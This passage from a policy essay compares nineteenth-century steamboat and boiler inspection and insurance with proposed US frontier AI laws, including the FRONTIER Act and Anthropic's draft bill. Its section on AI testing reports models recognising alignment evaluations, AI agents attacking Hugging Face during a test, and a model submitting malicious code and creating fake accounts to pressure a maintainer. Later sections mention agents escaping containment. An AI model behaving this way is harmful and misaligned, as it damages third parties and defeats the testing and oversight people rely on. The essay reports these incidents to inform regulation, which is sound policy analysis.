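Anthropic's own draft, which Politico published in October, gives the government much less power. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that Commerce would have to persuade a federal court before it could block anything. The danger would have to be foreseeable and imminent, exceed the same thresholds of 50 casualties or $1 billion, and come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control. According to Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, the court would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators.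 The court would also have to consider how blocking would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft does not require the court to consider the harm from leaving the model in use.

The draft is surprising because in June Anthropic had asked Congress to let the government block or delay dangerous deployments (Quartz, 2026). Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, said the draft put the June proposals into legislative language and left out some things Anthropic would like to see in law. Mowshowitz (2026) replies in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that a company circulating a bill is still asking for what is in it. That seems right, although a draft is easier to change than a law.

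Senate negotiators have a third version, but no text is public. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that developers would have a duty to design models with the goal of preventing catastrophes. The government could block unsafe releases, and developers could challenge a block in federal court. In September, the negotiators still disagreed about who should run the tests. Senator Amy Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts. Newsquawk, citing Punchbowl, attributes a later delay to disagreements with Anthropic, which objected to giving the Commerce Department a continuing power to stop models.

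| System or proposal | Who inspects | Who pays | Who can block | What somebody must show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1852 steamboat act | Salaried federal inspectors | Owners, through the customs collector | Local inspectors, by refusing a certificate | The owner must satisfy the inspectors |
| FRONTIER Act | Licensed private verifiers | Presumably developers | Secretary of Commerce | The Secretary must show an imminent catastrophic risk |
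| Senate draft | In dispute | Not public | The government, subject to challenge in court | Not public |
| Anthropic's draft | Private evaluators without a licence | Developers may pay | A federal court, at Commerce's request | Commerce must prove a foreseeable, imminent risk |

Both published bills let a model stay in use until somebody shows that it is dangerous, whereas the 1852 act required a boat to be shown safe before it could leave the dock. Lindsey illustrates how much this difference can matter with *United States v. Lexington Mill & Elevator Co.* (1914). The Supreme Court held that regulators who wanted to ban a food with an added substance had to prove that the substance might make it harmful, so doubtful products stayed on sale while the government gathered evidence.

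Anthropic is right that blocking a safe model is also harmful. At $300 million a week, a mistaken 45-day order would cost the developer in the example about $1.9 billion. Most of that might go to rivals, so suppose society loses only $190 million. The order is then worthwhile if it lowers the chance of a $1 billion accident by more than 19 percentage points, or the chance of a $1 trillion disaster by more than about 0.02 points.

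The evidence needed to block a model should therefore depend on how bad the disaster could be, which a single requirement of imminent danger does not allow. The FRONTIER Act comes closer to this than Anthropic's draft, because its definition covers a risk that is "present or impending", and a small chance of an enormous disaster could qualify if the Secretary thought it material.

### Why no AI test works like the cold-water test

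Boilers burst from pressure, and the cold-water test applied more pressure than the boiler was supposed to meet in service. An AI model has no single measurement like pressure. An inspector can see whether the model does something dangerous in a set of trial tasks, but cannot make those tasks one and a half times as severe as the demands that users and criminals will later place on it.

A model can also pass every test and still misbehave often in use. If it behaves well in n independent trials, an inspector can be 95 percent confident that it misbehaves in no more than about 3/n of such tasks. A thousand clean trials are therefore consistent with a misbehavior rate of 0.3 percent, which would mean 3,000 incidents a day if customers gave the model a million such tasks daily.

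This calculation assumes that the model behaves in trials as it does in ordinary use. A boiler behaves the same way whether or not anyone is testing it, but AI models often recognise tests. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that in 96 percent of cases, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which checks whether a model pursues goals its developer did not intend.

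A model that suspects a test may not change its behaviour, but if it always behaved well in those cases, only 40 of the thousand trials would give the inspector evidence of its ordinary behaviour. Forty clean trials are consistent with misbehaviour in about 7 percent of real tasks, a rate far too high for an agent with access to other people's computers.

Tests of ability are less exposed to this problem but have other limits. Completing a dangerous task shows that a model can do it, but a failure may only mean that the testers didn't find the right way to draw out the ability, and someone else may find it later. A developer can also give a model new tools after the test, much as the *Sultana*'s crew patched a boiler after the yearly inspection.

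Some AI tests are themselves dangerous. The cold-water test was safe even when a boiler failed it, but OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute described a similar accident in one of its own tests that July, when Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted. A law that required more testing without rules for containing the tests could add to the danger.

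The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) raises a related problem in its critique of OpenAI's blueprint for federal regulation. Important duties in the blueprint, including evaluations for severe risks, depend on earlier steps that it leaves out. Congress was in a better position when it passed the 1852 steamboat act, because engineers already had a working boiler test.

Inspectors can still check many things without predicting what a model will do, such as whether the test environment is isolated, whether staff monitor every training run, and whether the company would notice an escape before the victim did. These checks are more like inspecting a steamboat's pumps and water gauges than testing its boilers with cold water, and the pump rules may have mattered as much as the boiler test. If California's allegations are correct, inspectors making these checks would probably have found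 several faults at OpenAI before the attack. A certificate based on them could reasonably state that the developer has working precautions, but not that the model is safe.

### Lindsey's lessons from the steamboat acts

Lindsey argues that laws on new technologies succeed only when they include technical expertise, central oversight and a way to adapt. In Lindsey's view, the 1838 act failed because it was vague and left the standard to whichever inspector a judge appointed. The 1852 act added technical detail, and the 1871 act a central authority. Lindsey uses these lessons to criticise S.B. 1047, a California bill on frontier AI that the governor vetoed in 2024.

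The history supports the lesson about expertise, since steamboat inspections had no measurable effect until the 1852 act gave inspectors a real test and detailed standards.

The steamboat record gives less support to the lesson about central oversight, because explosions fell sharply well before the central service existed. Lindsey accepts that the 1852 act made steamboats safer but blames the *Sultana* explosion on leaving enforcement to local officials. One wartime disaster is weak evidence that local enforcement was the problem. Lindsey also says that accidents continued after 1852, citing a book printed in 1846. Accidents did continue, but that doesn't show that a central office would have prevented them.

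The 1852 system applied a single standard and barred owners from taking a rejected boat to another board, which may explain more of its success. A single national regulator could easily cover the few frontier developers, so inconsistency between local offices is a minor concern. But inconsistency between private verifiers could cause much the same problem.

Lindsey's lesson about adaptation is in tension with the praise for detail. The 1852 act worked even though Congress fixed its technical numbers in the statute. Lindsey also faults S.B. 1047 for leaving technical details to a state agency, although most laws adapt this way. An agency can change a rule in months, while Congress took nineteen years to replace the 1852 act.

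Detailed rules did worse in another of Lindsey's examples. In 1865 the British Parliament limited mechanical road vehicles to four miles an hour in the country and two in towns, and required someone to walk ahead with a red flag. Legislators had steam engines of up to fourteen tons in mind, but the speed limits still applied to one-ton motor cars in the 1890s. Boiler design changed slowly enough for fixed numerical limits to stay useful for years. AI models change much faster, so Lindsey is probably right that a frontier AI law needs a way to adapt, though the steamboat record doesn't prove it.

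One strength of the FRONTIER Act is that it lets inspection methods change with the science. King, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, praises it for licensing verifiers instead of writing technical standards into law. Verifiers can improve their methods, and the Under Secretary must revoke the licence of any verifier whose methods become obsolete. Hashim says that under Anthropic's draft, by contrast, Commerce could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model.

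The FRONTIER Act applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and the Under Secretary may raise that threshold but not lower it. If developers halved the computing needed for a given level of ability every year, then in two years they could match a model that is just above the threshold today with a quarter of the computing. The new model would be equally dangerous but fall outside the bill.

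Lindsey makes a similar criticism of S.B. 1047, whose threshold combined the same number of operations with a training cost of $100 million. Lindsey cites a projection that the cost of such a training run will fall from about $155 million in 2024 to $31 million in 2029. Lindsey also cites DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model that was trained with about 3 percent of the threshold amount of computing and outscored frontier models from a few months earlier on one benchmark. Anthropic's June proposal set the threshold at 10²⁵ operations, one-tenth of the FRONTIER Act's.

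### Keeping the inspectors independent

Economists use the term capture for the influence an industry can gain over the officials who regulate it. Lindsey's example is the federal Meat Inspection Act of 1906. The largest meatpackers first opposed inspection, then supported it once they saw it could restore public confidence at the taxpayers' expense. Smaller competitors found it harder to meet the new requirements, and inspectors worked closely with the companies they inspected. Lindsey describes capture as a persistent risk in meat inspection but does not show that it led inspectors to pass more bad meat.

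The main danger in Anthropic's draft is competition between evaluators. They would register with the Commerce Department and certify their own competence, and a developer could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI predicts that they would compete to offer the "least bothersome audits" at the lowest price. Steamboat inspectors competed similarly for fees under the 1838 act. The ban on result-dependent payment would not prevent this, because a developer could hire a different evaluator next time.

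Licensing would solve only part of the problem. Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification, favours a competitive market of verifiers in which the government can revoke the licence of one whose work fails in practice. But disasters are rare. If a careless verifier has three clients, each with a 1 percent chance of a disaster every year, there is an 86 percent chance that none of them has one in five years. During that time the verifier may look as good as a careful one and charge less. The Under Secretary could act before a disaster, but only with enough technical staff to discover that the verifier's work was poor.

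Congress has considered paying for such staff. The June House draft would have given CAISI $100 million a year for three years, along with licence fees and permission to pay technical experts more, according to Roll Call. The FRONTIER Act contains no such funding, and its only fee covers the cost of registering developers.

The strictest independence rules could also exclude the best inspectors. Lindsey points out that the 1838 act barred anyone with a stake in building steamboats from inspecting them, which left few candidates who understood them. Frontier AI has the same problem, because many people who understand the largest models work for the companies that build them or own shares in those companies. Requiring inspectors to sell their shares and wait before returning to a developer would exclude fewer people than banning anyone who had ever worked for one.

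The FRONTIER Act would protect verifiers from lawsuits over catastrophes, except in cases of death or serious injury where the victim proves wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. Without some protection, few organisations would take the work, since one lawsuit could ruin them. But this much protection leaves loss of the licence as almost the only penalty for carelessness. The bill sets no fine even for a verifier that knowingly misreports, whereas a steamboat inspector who did so could go to prison.

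Politicians can also misuse inspection. A new administration replaced several good steamboat inspectors for partisan reasons in 1853, and a government could block a model to punish a company it disliked. Hashim thinks Anthropic wrote its draft with this fear in mind, after the executive branch had targeted the company. The FRONTIER Act guards against such misuse by making its own procedure the only way for the President or any federal agency to stop a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. This seems better than requiring a trial before any order takes effect, because Commerce could still act in an emergency but would have to justify the order within weeks.

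### Whether a certificate should be a defence

A safe harbour would protect developers with a valid certificate from liability, giving them a reason to welcome inspection and answer questions honestly. The FRONTIER Act offers no such protection. It would also leave generally applicable state laws in force, which should include ordinary negligence law, so a developer with a favourable report could still be sued.

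Judge Taft took the same approach to the steamboat acts in *Curran v. Cheeseman*. He had good reason to, since both the *Louisiana* and the *New World* had passed inspection before they exploded.

A safe harbour based on a weak certificate would make developers less careful. In the earlier invented example, a strictly liable developer with $200 billion in assets spends $1 billion on precautions. Suppose a certificate ended its liability and required only that the model's benefits exceed its risk. If the model met that standard without any precautions, the developer would spend nothing on them, and expected harm would rise from $4 billion to $10 billion.

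The developer wouldn't apply for a voluntary certificate that required $3 billion of precautions, because its total expected cost without one is only $1.8 billion. If the law required those precautions and enforced the requirement, the developer would take them with or without a safe harbour. The safe harbour would then mainly determine whether victims were paid.

It would be better to use a favourable report to decide who has to prove negligence. A developer that had no such report, or that had withheld information from the verifier, would face a presumption of negligence like the one in the 1838 steamboat act. Otherwise, the victim would have to prove negligence in the ordinary way. Developers would still have a reason to cooperate, but a careless company could not escape liability by passing a weak test. People harmed by a careful developer would still need strict liability to recover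 anything.

Unfavourable reports could be even more useful in court. The FRONTIER Act would make developers publish a version of each assessment within 30 days, including any weaknesses the verifier found. A victim could then show that the developer had known about a fault and failed to fix it, as a steamboat passenger could with an inspector's written repair notice. The developer could remove details of its safeguards from the published version, but it would have to keep a full copy for at least five years, which a court could order it to produce. The risk of a report being used as evidence would give developers a strong reason to fix the faults it lists, and some reason to prefer a verifier that writes vague reports.

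## Insurance as a source of inspection and payment

An insurer would have a stronger reason to inspect carefully than a verifier under the FRONTIER Act, because an insurer that wrongly approved a developer would have to pay for a resulting accident, while a verifier would risk little more than its licence. Insurers have inspected factory boilers in Britain and the United States since the mid-nineteenth century. Weil wants to require AI developers to buy insurance.

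### How an insurer affects safety

An insurer takes on the cost of a customer's accidents in return for a premium. To keep that cost down, it can inspect its customers, refuse those who lack certain precautions, and charge more where the danger is greater. Suppose the developer in the earlier example insures against the $10 billion accident. If it spends $1 billion on precautions, the chance of the accident is 3 percent and the insurer expects to pay $300 million. Spending $3 billion lowers the chance to 0.5 percent and the expected payment to $50 million. An insurer that can see the difference will charge the more careful developer $250 million less.

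But an uninsured developer that could pay for the accident would save the same $250 million in expected damages. Accurate premiums therefore only preserve the incentive that strict liability already creates. If the insurer charges every developer the same, that incentive disappears. Economists call this moral hazard, and the Senate committee complained about it in the case of steamboats in 1840.

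Insurance can improve safety when a company would otherwise do too little. A developer that wrongly puts the chance of the accident at 0.3 percent expects to pay only $30 million, and a $300 million premium would correct that error. Insurance also charges a company in advance for the risk of damages it could never pay. The Institute for Law & AI gives another reason, using fire insurance as an example. Fireproofing one house also protects the houses next door, so an insurer that covers the whole neighbourhood gains more from it than any single owner does. An insurer of several AI developers might similarly fund research on containing agents when each developer would rather leave that research to the others.

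### The boiler insurers

Inspection of factory boilers in Britain began without insurance. Sir William Fairbairn, an engineer who often gave evidence at inquests into explosions, founded an association of steam users in Manchester in January 1855. Bartrip (1980), in *The State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain*, reports that 271 of the 635 users he invited had joined by then. Members paid £2 to join and 30 shillings a year for each boiler. The association's inspectors gave them written reports but could only advise. Fairbairn hoped that private inspection would remove "any pretence for Government inspection".

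The association refused to insure its members because it thought insurance would encourage carelessness that "should be punished rather than rewarded". But a rival company began selling inspection and insurance together in 1859, and by 1864 the association had lost so much business that it agreed to pay if a boiler it had inspected exploded.

The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company opened in 1866, the year after the *Sultana* disaster, and was the only boiler insurer in the United States for seventeen years. Fitch's *Some Distinctive Features of Steam Boiler Underwriting*, written for the company's fiftieth anniversary year, gives its first rates as 1 to 1.5 percent of the sum insured, depending on the steam pressure. A factory with two boilers and $4,000 of cover paid $40 to $60 a year. By 1916 thirteen companies sold boiler insurance in the country, and they spent about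 half of their premium income on inspection.

That is a surprisingly large share for a business that could have collected premiums without inspecting. British figures may explain why. About 48 boilers a year exploded in the 1860s, out of an estimated 100,000 to 200,000, or roughly one in every 2,000 to 4,000. Many owners took out a policy for a nominal sum, perhaps £100, to get a cheap inspection. On average, an insurer would pay out a shilling a year or less on such a policy, while the Manchester association charged 30 shillings to inspect a boiler. No insurer would spend close to 30 shillings to avoid a one-shilling loss, and Bartrip found that insurers with little at stake sometimes didn't inspect.

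Boiler insurers inspected mainly because their customers wanted inspections and paid for them. A factory owner whose boiler exploded could lose the building, the machinery and weeks of production. The early Hartford policies covered only the boilers, machinery and buildings, and policies covering injuries and other people's property came later. Owners had less to fear from victims' lawsuits. In 1871, an engineer told a British parliamentary committee that he knew of no lawsuit against a boiler user under Lord Campbell's Act.

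### Whether insured boilers were safer

In 1915, according to figures Fitch reprints, the inspectors recorded 178,992 boiler defects and judged 22,077 of them dangerous. These included 118 cases of low water and 453 overloaded safety valves, two of the main dangers on the western rivers. Some of these boilers would probably have exploded without inspection.

It is harder to establish how many explosions this prevented. Bartrip describes the inspecting companies' safety records as good but gives no separate explosion rates for insured and uninsured boilers. Such a comparison would also be misleading on its own, because owners chose whether to insure, and a witness told the parliamentary committee that the firms paying for inspection were already careful. If careful owners' boilers exploded at a rate of 1 in 6,000 a year and other boilers at 1 in 2,000, and only careful owners insured, insured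 boilers would look three times as safe even if the inspections achieved nothing.

Fitch believed experience had shown that inspection lowered claims as a share of premiums. But claims also fall when an insurer drops its worst customers, and British insurers could do little else with an owner who ignored them. Charles Thompson, chairman of one insurer, told the committee that his company could only refuse to renew the policy. Some boilers it had rejected stayed in use, and some of those exploded. Other owners would not stop production for a full inspection, so the inspector either looked at the outside of the boiler or gave up the customer.

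In 1870 independent inspectors covered fewer than 20,000 British boilers, at most a fifth of the total. If the inspected boilers were as dangerous as the average boiler, perfect inspection could have prevented at most a fifth of explosions. Deaths from boiler explosions fell from 71 a year in the 1860s to about 41 a year between 1878 and 1885, but boilermakers were switching from wrought iron to stronger steel in the same period.

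Private inspection also helped prevent public inspection. In July 1869, board members of one insurer went to London to lobby against a bill for compulsory inspection, and the bill's sponsors withdrew it the next month. Parliament later set up a committee on boiler explosions, chaired by a member of the Manchester association's committee. In 1871 the parliamentary committee rejected compulsory inspection and recommended making the user of a burst boiler prove that the cause was beyond his control, much as Congress had done in 1838. Parliament did not adopt that recommendation, and its Boiler Explosions Act of 1882 provided only for inquiries after an explosion.

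By contrast, most American railway locomotives had no insurance, and their boilers had an exceptionally bad record. The Interstate Commerce Commission, a federal agency, then took control of their design and inspection. Fitch saw a noticeable drop in explosions within a year or two. That is too short a time to prove much, but the drop suggests that boilers could become safer without an insurer.

### What cover exists for AI

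Insurers have mostly responded to AI by limiting what they will pay for. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wordings for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability policies. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a much broader exclusion for some of its policies, which applies to almost any use of AI. Exclusions protect insurers from losses they cannot estimate, but also remove their reason to inspect the AI systems.

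A few specialists do inspect AI before insuring it. Armilla, which sells cover through Lloyd's of London, assesses a customer's AI model and pays for certain losses if the model later performs much worse. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up, has outside auditors test AI agents against its own safety standard and offers insurance to companies that pass. This is close to what Hartford did. But these policies are mostly for businesses that use AI or build products with it, and wouldn't cover a disaster caused by a frontier developer.

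The developers themselves have little cover. *Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms* reports that OpenAI had up to $300 million of insurance for emerging AI risks in 2025, although one person familiar with the policy said the amount was much lower. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon said of model providers, "we don't yet have enough capacity". OpenAI considered setting aside some of its investors' money instead, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds to cover multi-billion dollar AI*. It would then keep its full incentive to avoid accidents, but no outsider would check its precautions.

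When Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public on 26 October 2026, it warned that its insurance policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" for AI incidents, as Zeballos-Roig (2026) reports in *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*. EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) adds that insurers may lack the expertise as well as the money. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, found that the company has also promised to cover some other parties' losses without limit, and that insurance did not fully pay for its $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

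The warning is partly routine, because companies have to list their risks for investors, but it is believable given how little insurance OpenAI could buy. Anthropic's money is a better guide to what victims could collect. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts it at $131 billion, which would easily pay for another Hugging Face attack. But he also counts about $800 billion of commitments to buy computing power, and after a disaster the suppliers of that computing power might compete with victims for what was left.

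### Weil's compulsory cover

Weil wants the law to require liability insurance before a company trains or deploys an advanced AI system. The Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026) summarises his current proposal, in which the required cover rises with a model's potentially dangerous capabilities. It might range from very little for a model that could only write marketing copy to billions for one that could break into well-defended networks. Punitive damages would deal with the risks that nobody will insure, and part of those damages would go to a fund for AI safety.

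The main weakness of the British system was that a factory owner could drop the insurer and keep the boiler running. Compulsory insurance would fix this, because a developer that lost its cover would have to stop. An insurer's refusal would then have the same effect as a steamboat inspector's refusal of a certificate. The requirement would also apply to careless companies that would never buy insurance by choice.

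AI insurers have far less loss data than boiler insurers, who could count explosions. Marten's *Records of Steam Boiler Explosions* (1872) summarizes the explosion records of the British insurer where he was chief engineer. Another essay from the Institute for Law & AI points out that an insurer may never learn that AI contributed to a loss. *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that few precedents establish whether the developer or the user pays when an agent does damage, so an insurer has to guess who will owe the money as well as how likely an accident is.

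Some of this is fixable. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* proposes a federal database of AI incidents, modelled on the one pilots use to report safety problems. AI Frontiers' *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* describes an exercise in which insurers estimate what a hypothetical attack would cost them, including damage to a cloud network that takes a week to restore. The exercise helps insurers estimate the size of a loss but not its probability. Fitch thought the timing and cost of the worst boiler disasters were as unpredictable as an earthquake's, and that good inspection was the sensible response. Boiler insurers never solved the problem of rare disasters, but they had thousands of minor defects to learn from. AI insurers could learn in the same way from reports of agents escaping during tests.

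An insurer will demand expensive precautions only if it has enough of its own capital at stake. Suppose the law requires $10 billion of cover, far more than OpenAI reportedly had. If the developer in the example raises its spending on precautions from $1 billion to $3 billion, the insurer's expected payout falls by $250 million for the smaller accident. It falls by only another $30 million for the $1 trillion disaster, because the insurer would pay at most $10 billion of that bill too. An insurer will not insist on $2 billion of extra precautions to save $280 million, and if it did, a competitor could offer the developer cheaper terms.

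The developer would need about $467 billion of cover against the disaster, on top of its own $200 billion, for insurance alone to make the $3 billion precautions the cheapest choice. That is more than 1,500 times OpenAI's reported maximum. No developer could buy that much, so a law requiring it would amount to a ban. Legislators might want a ban for the most dangerous models, but they should say so openly instead of leaving insurers to impose it by accident.

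**Correlated losses.** An insurer with 10,000 boilers, each with a 1 in 3,000 chance of exploding in a year, expects about three explosions a year. It would see more than ten less than once in a thousand years, because one boiler's explosion is rarely connected to another's. If it instead insures 10,000 businesses that all use the same AI model, and a flaw that affects every one of them has a 1 in 3,000 chance of appearing in a year, the average number of claims is the same, but all 10,000 arrive together. Kalinich's greatest worry was a "systemic, correlated, aggregated risk" of this kind. To be safe, the insurer has to hold enough money to pay all the claims in a bad year, which raises premiums even for careful customers.

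Insurance creates moral hazard by weakening the incentive under strict liability to take precautions that outsiders can't observe, because an insurer can't lower the premium for them. The usual remedy is to make the customer pay part of each loss. If a developer had to pay the first $2 billion of a $10 billion accident, it would keep a fifth of its incentive to take these precautions. Insurers can also raise the next year's premium after a claim, but this does little to prevent accidents that happen once in a company's lifetime.

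### The nuclear pool

Congress faced a similar shortage of insurance when private companies began building nuclear reactors. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, insurers offered $60 million of cover for each plant and the government promised another $500 million. From 1975 Congress replaced most of the government's promise with a pool paid for by the industry. The owner of each large plant now has to buy about $500 million of insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of every large reactor in the country contribute up to about $160 million per reactor, whichever plant was at fault. The insurance and contributions together come to roughly $16 billion. The industry owes nothing above that, and Congress has to decide what else to do for the victims. After a serious release of radiation, the owner also gives up the defence that it was careful, which makes its liability close to strict.

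The pool provides money that no insurer would, and owners pay into it only after an accident happens. Since one owner's carelessness can cost all the others money, they also have a reason to watch each other. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the industry set up an institute that sends experts to evaluate every plant, and a mutual insurer uses the institute's ratings when setting premiums for damage to the plants themselves. Government inspectors also visit, so the care owners take in running their plants can't be attributed to the pool alone.

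An AI version would need larger contributions from fewer companies. Suppose five developers each face the $1 trillion disaster from the earlier example. Each must contribute up to $50 billion if any of them causes it, and the law caps their combined liability at $250 billion. The table shows each developer's cost if it decides on precautions alone and if all five agree on the same precautions.

| Spending on precautions by each developer | Cost of its own precautions and its own disasters | Cost including its share of the others' disasters |
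|---|---|---|
| $0 | $0.5bn | $2.5bn |
| $1bn | $1.2bn | $2.0bn |
| $3bn | $3.05bn | $3.25bn |

A developer deciding alone would spend nothing, since it pays only a fifth of the capped bill for its own disaster. That is worse than ordinary strict liability, under which a developer with $200 billion would spend $1 billion. If the five developers could enforce an agreement among themselves, they would spend $1 billion each. They would spend $3 billion each only if their contributions rose to about $133 billion each. The pool would therefore give victims more money than a single developer could, but it would make developers more careful only if they could inspect each other's work and punish cheating. Rivals may be reluctant to open their laboratories to each other, so the inspectors would have to work for the pool or the government.

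The cap is also harder to justify for AI. In 1957 it encouraged companies to enter an industry that the government wanted to create. Frontier AI developers have entered their industry without a cap, and adding one would reduce how much the richest of them could lose.

### When insurance would add to safety spending

Insurance is most promising for accidents like the Hugging Face attack, where the damage may run to millions of dollars instead of billions. An insurer could afford the claim, learn from regular incidents and check for precautions that are already understood, such as isolating test environments and monitoring agents. This could make developers safer only if the policy covered harm to outsiders, the insurer had access to the developer's records and systems, and the premium depended on what the insurer's inspectors found.

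Insurers won't necessarily build this kind of inspection by themselves. CSIS notes that cyber insurance took about twenty years to mature and still never developed a way to verify customers' security well enough to "discipline risk rather than merely price it". According to Semafor, cyber insurers adapted to heavy early losses largely by raising premiums, narrowing their cover and using better risk models. These measures protect the insurer, but a higher premium doesn't improve safety if customers can't reduce the premium by being more careful.

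Compulsory insurance against disasters that would bankrupt a developer is worth having mostly because it would provide some money to victims, who would otherwise get very little. But the insurer would have too little at stake to demand the most expensive precautions, so the government would have to require them directly.

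## Where the steamboat comparison fails

A government that ordered AI developers to take expensive precautions would need a way to tell whether the precautions worked. Congress could judge steamboat precautions by the boilers that exploded every year, but frontier AI offers much less evidence of that kind. It also differs from steamboating in how well experts understand the danger, who controls it, where it arises and how fast it changes. Some of these differences weaken liability more than inspection, and others do the opposite.

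### Learning from accidents

Estimates that Langlois and colleagues compiled imply that boilers exploded on the western rivers at least twice a year from 1825 to 1860, with a peak of 17 explosions in 1848. In 1869, Scientific American's *Boiler Explosions* described reports of explosions arriving almost daily and blamed a very large share of the explosions on carelessness or mismanagement.

Steamboat accidents were frequent enough that people could quickly tell whether a law was working. Explosions on the western rivers averaged about 13 a year from 1845 to 1852, then fell to five in 1853. If the underlying rate had stayed at 13, the chance of five or fewer in a year would have been only about 1 percent.

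An AI catastrophe might happen once or never. Suppose frontier AI goes ten years without one. If the risk is the same every year and the years are independent, the highest yearly risk, p, that fits this record at 95 percent confidence is the solution to

(1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.05.

This gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or about 26 percent. A decade without a catastrophe is compatible with a one-in-four chance of catastrophe each year. It would take about 298 clean years to lower the limit to 1 percent. Counting each developer separately doesn't lower the overall limit. If five developers each have ten clean years, the limit for each falls to about 6 percent a year, but the chance that at least one causes a catastrophe in a given year could still be 26 percent.

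The lack of past cases weakens liability more than inspection, because insurers have little basis for setting a premium and developers can't predict what a court would award. An inspector can still stop a dangerous project before the first disaster, but can't tell from years without a disaster whether the checks work.

Near misses are the best available substitute. LawAI (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute all announced serious failures to contain AI agents in the weeks before late August. Suppose developers lose control of agents 80 times a year and one escape in 10,000 becomes a catastrophe, so the yearly risk is about 0.8 percent. If better containment cut the number of escapes to eight, the risk would fall to 0.08 percent, and inspectors would see fewer escapes within a year. But they could overestimate the improvement if models were also becoming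 more capable. If one escape in 1,000 became a catastrophe, eight escapes a year would bring the risk back to about 0.8 percent.

In 1852, Congress told the supervising inspectors to collect evidence from experienced steamboat people about the causes of explosions and how to prevent them. It required the Secretary of the Treasury to report the answers and recommend further laws. For AI, the evidence would have to include escapes that hurt nobody. Developers have little reason to publicise those, and the threat of a lawsuit discourages them further. Congress could require the reports and bar their use in court, but the victims of a later accident would then lose some of their evidence.

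### Understanding the causes

The Franklin Institute's experimenters could change the water level or pressure in a test boiler and see what happened. Their findings applied widely because most western boats used the same basic design.

Researchers can experiment on AI models too, and the tests are easier to repeat. They can run the same model thousands of times and change one sentence of its instructions, whereas a boiler that has burst can't be tested again. These tests can show that the sentence makes a dangerous act more or less likely, but they often can't show what inside the model produced the act, or whether a newer model will do the same. Testing can also miss capabilities. According to *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags*, OpenAI's own adversarial testing of GPT-4 missed numerous ones that emerged after its release.

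Poor understanding of AI weakens inspection, because an official can't require the AI equivalent of a doctor pump until somebody knows what it should do. It weakens negligence for the same reason. Strict liability avoids that problem, but the victim still has to prove that the model contributed to the harm. In an essay on insuring AI, Reddy contrasts this with a nuclear accident, where a clear chain of events links the reactor to the injury. A model that helps somebody make a biological weapon may be several steps away from the harm. Reddy suggests making developers more transparent, so that others can reconstruct those steps, and having the law presume some of what a victim can't prove.

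The steamboat acts partly support a legal presumption against AI companies. Congress adopted the presumption of negligence in 1838, when steamboat men still disagreed about why boilers burst, and it spared victims from having to settle the question. But victims didn't need help proving that steam had burned them. An AI law might have to presume that a particular model contributed to the harm, which is a much bigger step. If a criminal could have used any of three companies' models, a presumption against all three could make two uninvolved companies pay. It would be fairer to apply the presumption only to a company that failed to keep records that could have cleared it.

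### Shared control and open weights

A steamboat's owners hired its crew, so one business controlled most of what could go wrong. The developer that trains an AI model often shares control of the system with a deployer that builds it into a product and a user who gives it instructions.

Splitting the damages in the same way can leave everyone with too little reason to be careful. Suppose the developer could prevent $90 million of expected harm by spending $50 million. If a court would charge each of the three parties a third of the damages, the precaution would save the developer only $30 million, so the developer wouldn't take it. It would if it owed the victim the full amount, and it could then use contracts to make deployers pay for accidents they could have prevented more cheaply. Contracts won't help against a criminal user, who is unlikely to pay.

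Inspectors and courts also need to know who did what. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) proposes that developers document their safety practices throughout development and that the law set out who is responsible at each stage. With such records, a court could tell a fault in the original model from one a deployer introduced.

Congress faced a simpler version of this problem with boiler iron, since an owner couldn't easily tell whether a distant mill had made good plate. Under the 1852 act, anyone who deceptively stamped plates with another maker's name was liable for all the damage to anyone injured as a result, whether passenger, crew or bystander. This liability did not extend to a mill that honestly stamped bad iron with its own name.

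Open-weight models have no counterpart in steamboating. An inspector could keep a defective boat at the dock, but nobody can recall a model's weights once the developer has published them.

Inspection after release can therefore do little about an open-weight model, which makes inspection beforehand more important. Liability is also weaker, because the victim has to trace the harm to a copy and persuade a court to hold the developer responsible for what a stranger did with it. A government could require developers to test a version with the safeguards removed before publishing the weights, since somebody will probably make one. Rules that are too strict can also do harm. Lindsey reports that critics of California's S.B. 1047 feared legal liability would stop developers from sharing models and slow collaborative research.

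### Ports and borders

Congress enforced the steamboat acts through the customs collectors. In 1852 it barred them from issuing papers to a passenger steamer without satisfactory evidence that the steamer complied with the act. Under the 1838 act, the government could also seize an unlicensed boat to recover the penalty. A boat that worked the Ohio could not avoid American ports. However, Congress exempted foreign ships in 1852 and, as *Title 52 Steam Vessels* records, kept that exemption in 1871.

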